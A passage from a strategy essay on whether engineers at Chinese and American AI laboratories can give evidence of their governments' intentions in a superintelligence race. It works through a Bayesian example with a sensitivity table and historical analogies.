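### Does a laboratory know what its government wants?

The most serious doubt about lab-to-lab contact is that the participants may not know what their governments intend. Du Xiangwan could predict China's nuclear policy because he helped to run its weapons academy. A DeepSeek engineer probably has no idea what Xi Jinping would do with a decisive strategic advantage, and an Anthropic engineer can't speak for the Pentagon. Both could be honest and still mislead, like the Egyptian officers in 1973 who believed they were on an exercise.

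A government racing for superintelligence would probably need chips and engineers from its country's AI laboratories. Staff there might therefore notice that something had changed, even if they knew nothing about Xi's aims.

In the worked example, the build-up of data centres raised the estimated chance that the rival was aggressive to 36%, just above the one-third threshold for racing. Suppose American engineers then ask their Chinese counterparts whether anything unusual has happened, and hear that nothing has. If China is defensive, there is nothing to notice. If it is aggressive, suppose there is a 30% chance that the Chinese engineers have noticed something and cannot hide it. The revised estimate is:

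(0.7 × 0.355) ÷ (0.7 × 0.355 + 1 × 0.645) ≈ 28%

| Chance that engineers would notice an aggressive programme and show it | Estimate after they report nothing unusual |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 18% |

Even engineers who would probably miss a secret programme can therefore provide useful evidence. Their evidence is no longer useful if they would hide what they noticed, or if the state could build its programme without them. Biopreparat hid its purpose from many of its own staff, but it did not have to take scarce chips from commercial laboratories.

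Some questions are about the laboratories themselves, such as whether Chinese companies skip safety tests. An honest answer from their engineers would be useful even if it revealed nothing about Xi.

What a government allows its engineers to say is also some evidence of its intentions. Velikhov needed permission from the Soviet leadership before Americans could bring their seismometers to Kazakhstan, and that permission was better evidence than his personal courtesy. If Beijing let Chinese laboratories report their own accidents to American ones, it would be accepting some embarrassment that it could easily avoid. Washington could not send quite the same signal by leaving its companies alone, because they might share information for their own reasons. It would have to approve the exchanges publicly and keep lawyers and export officials from obstructing them.
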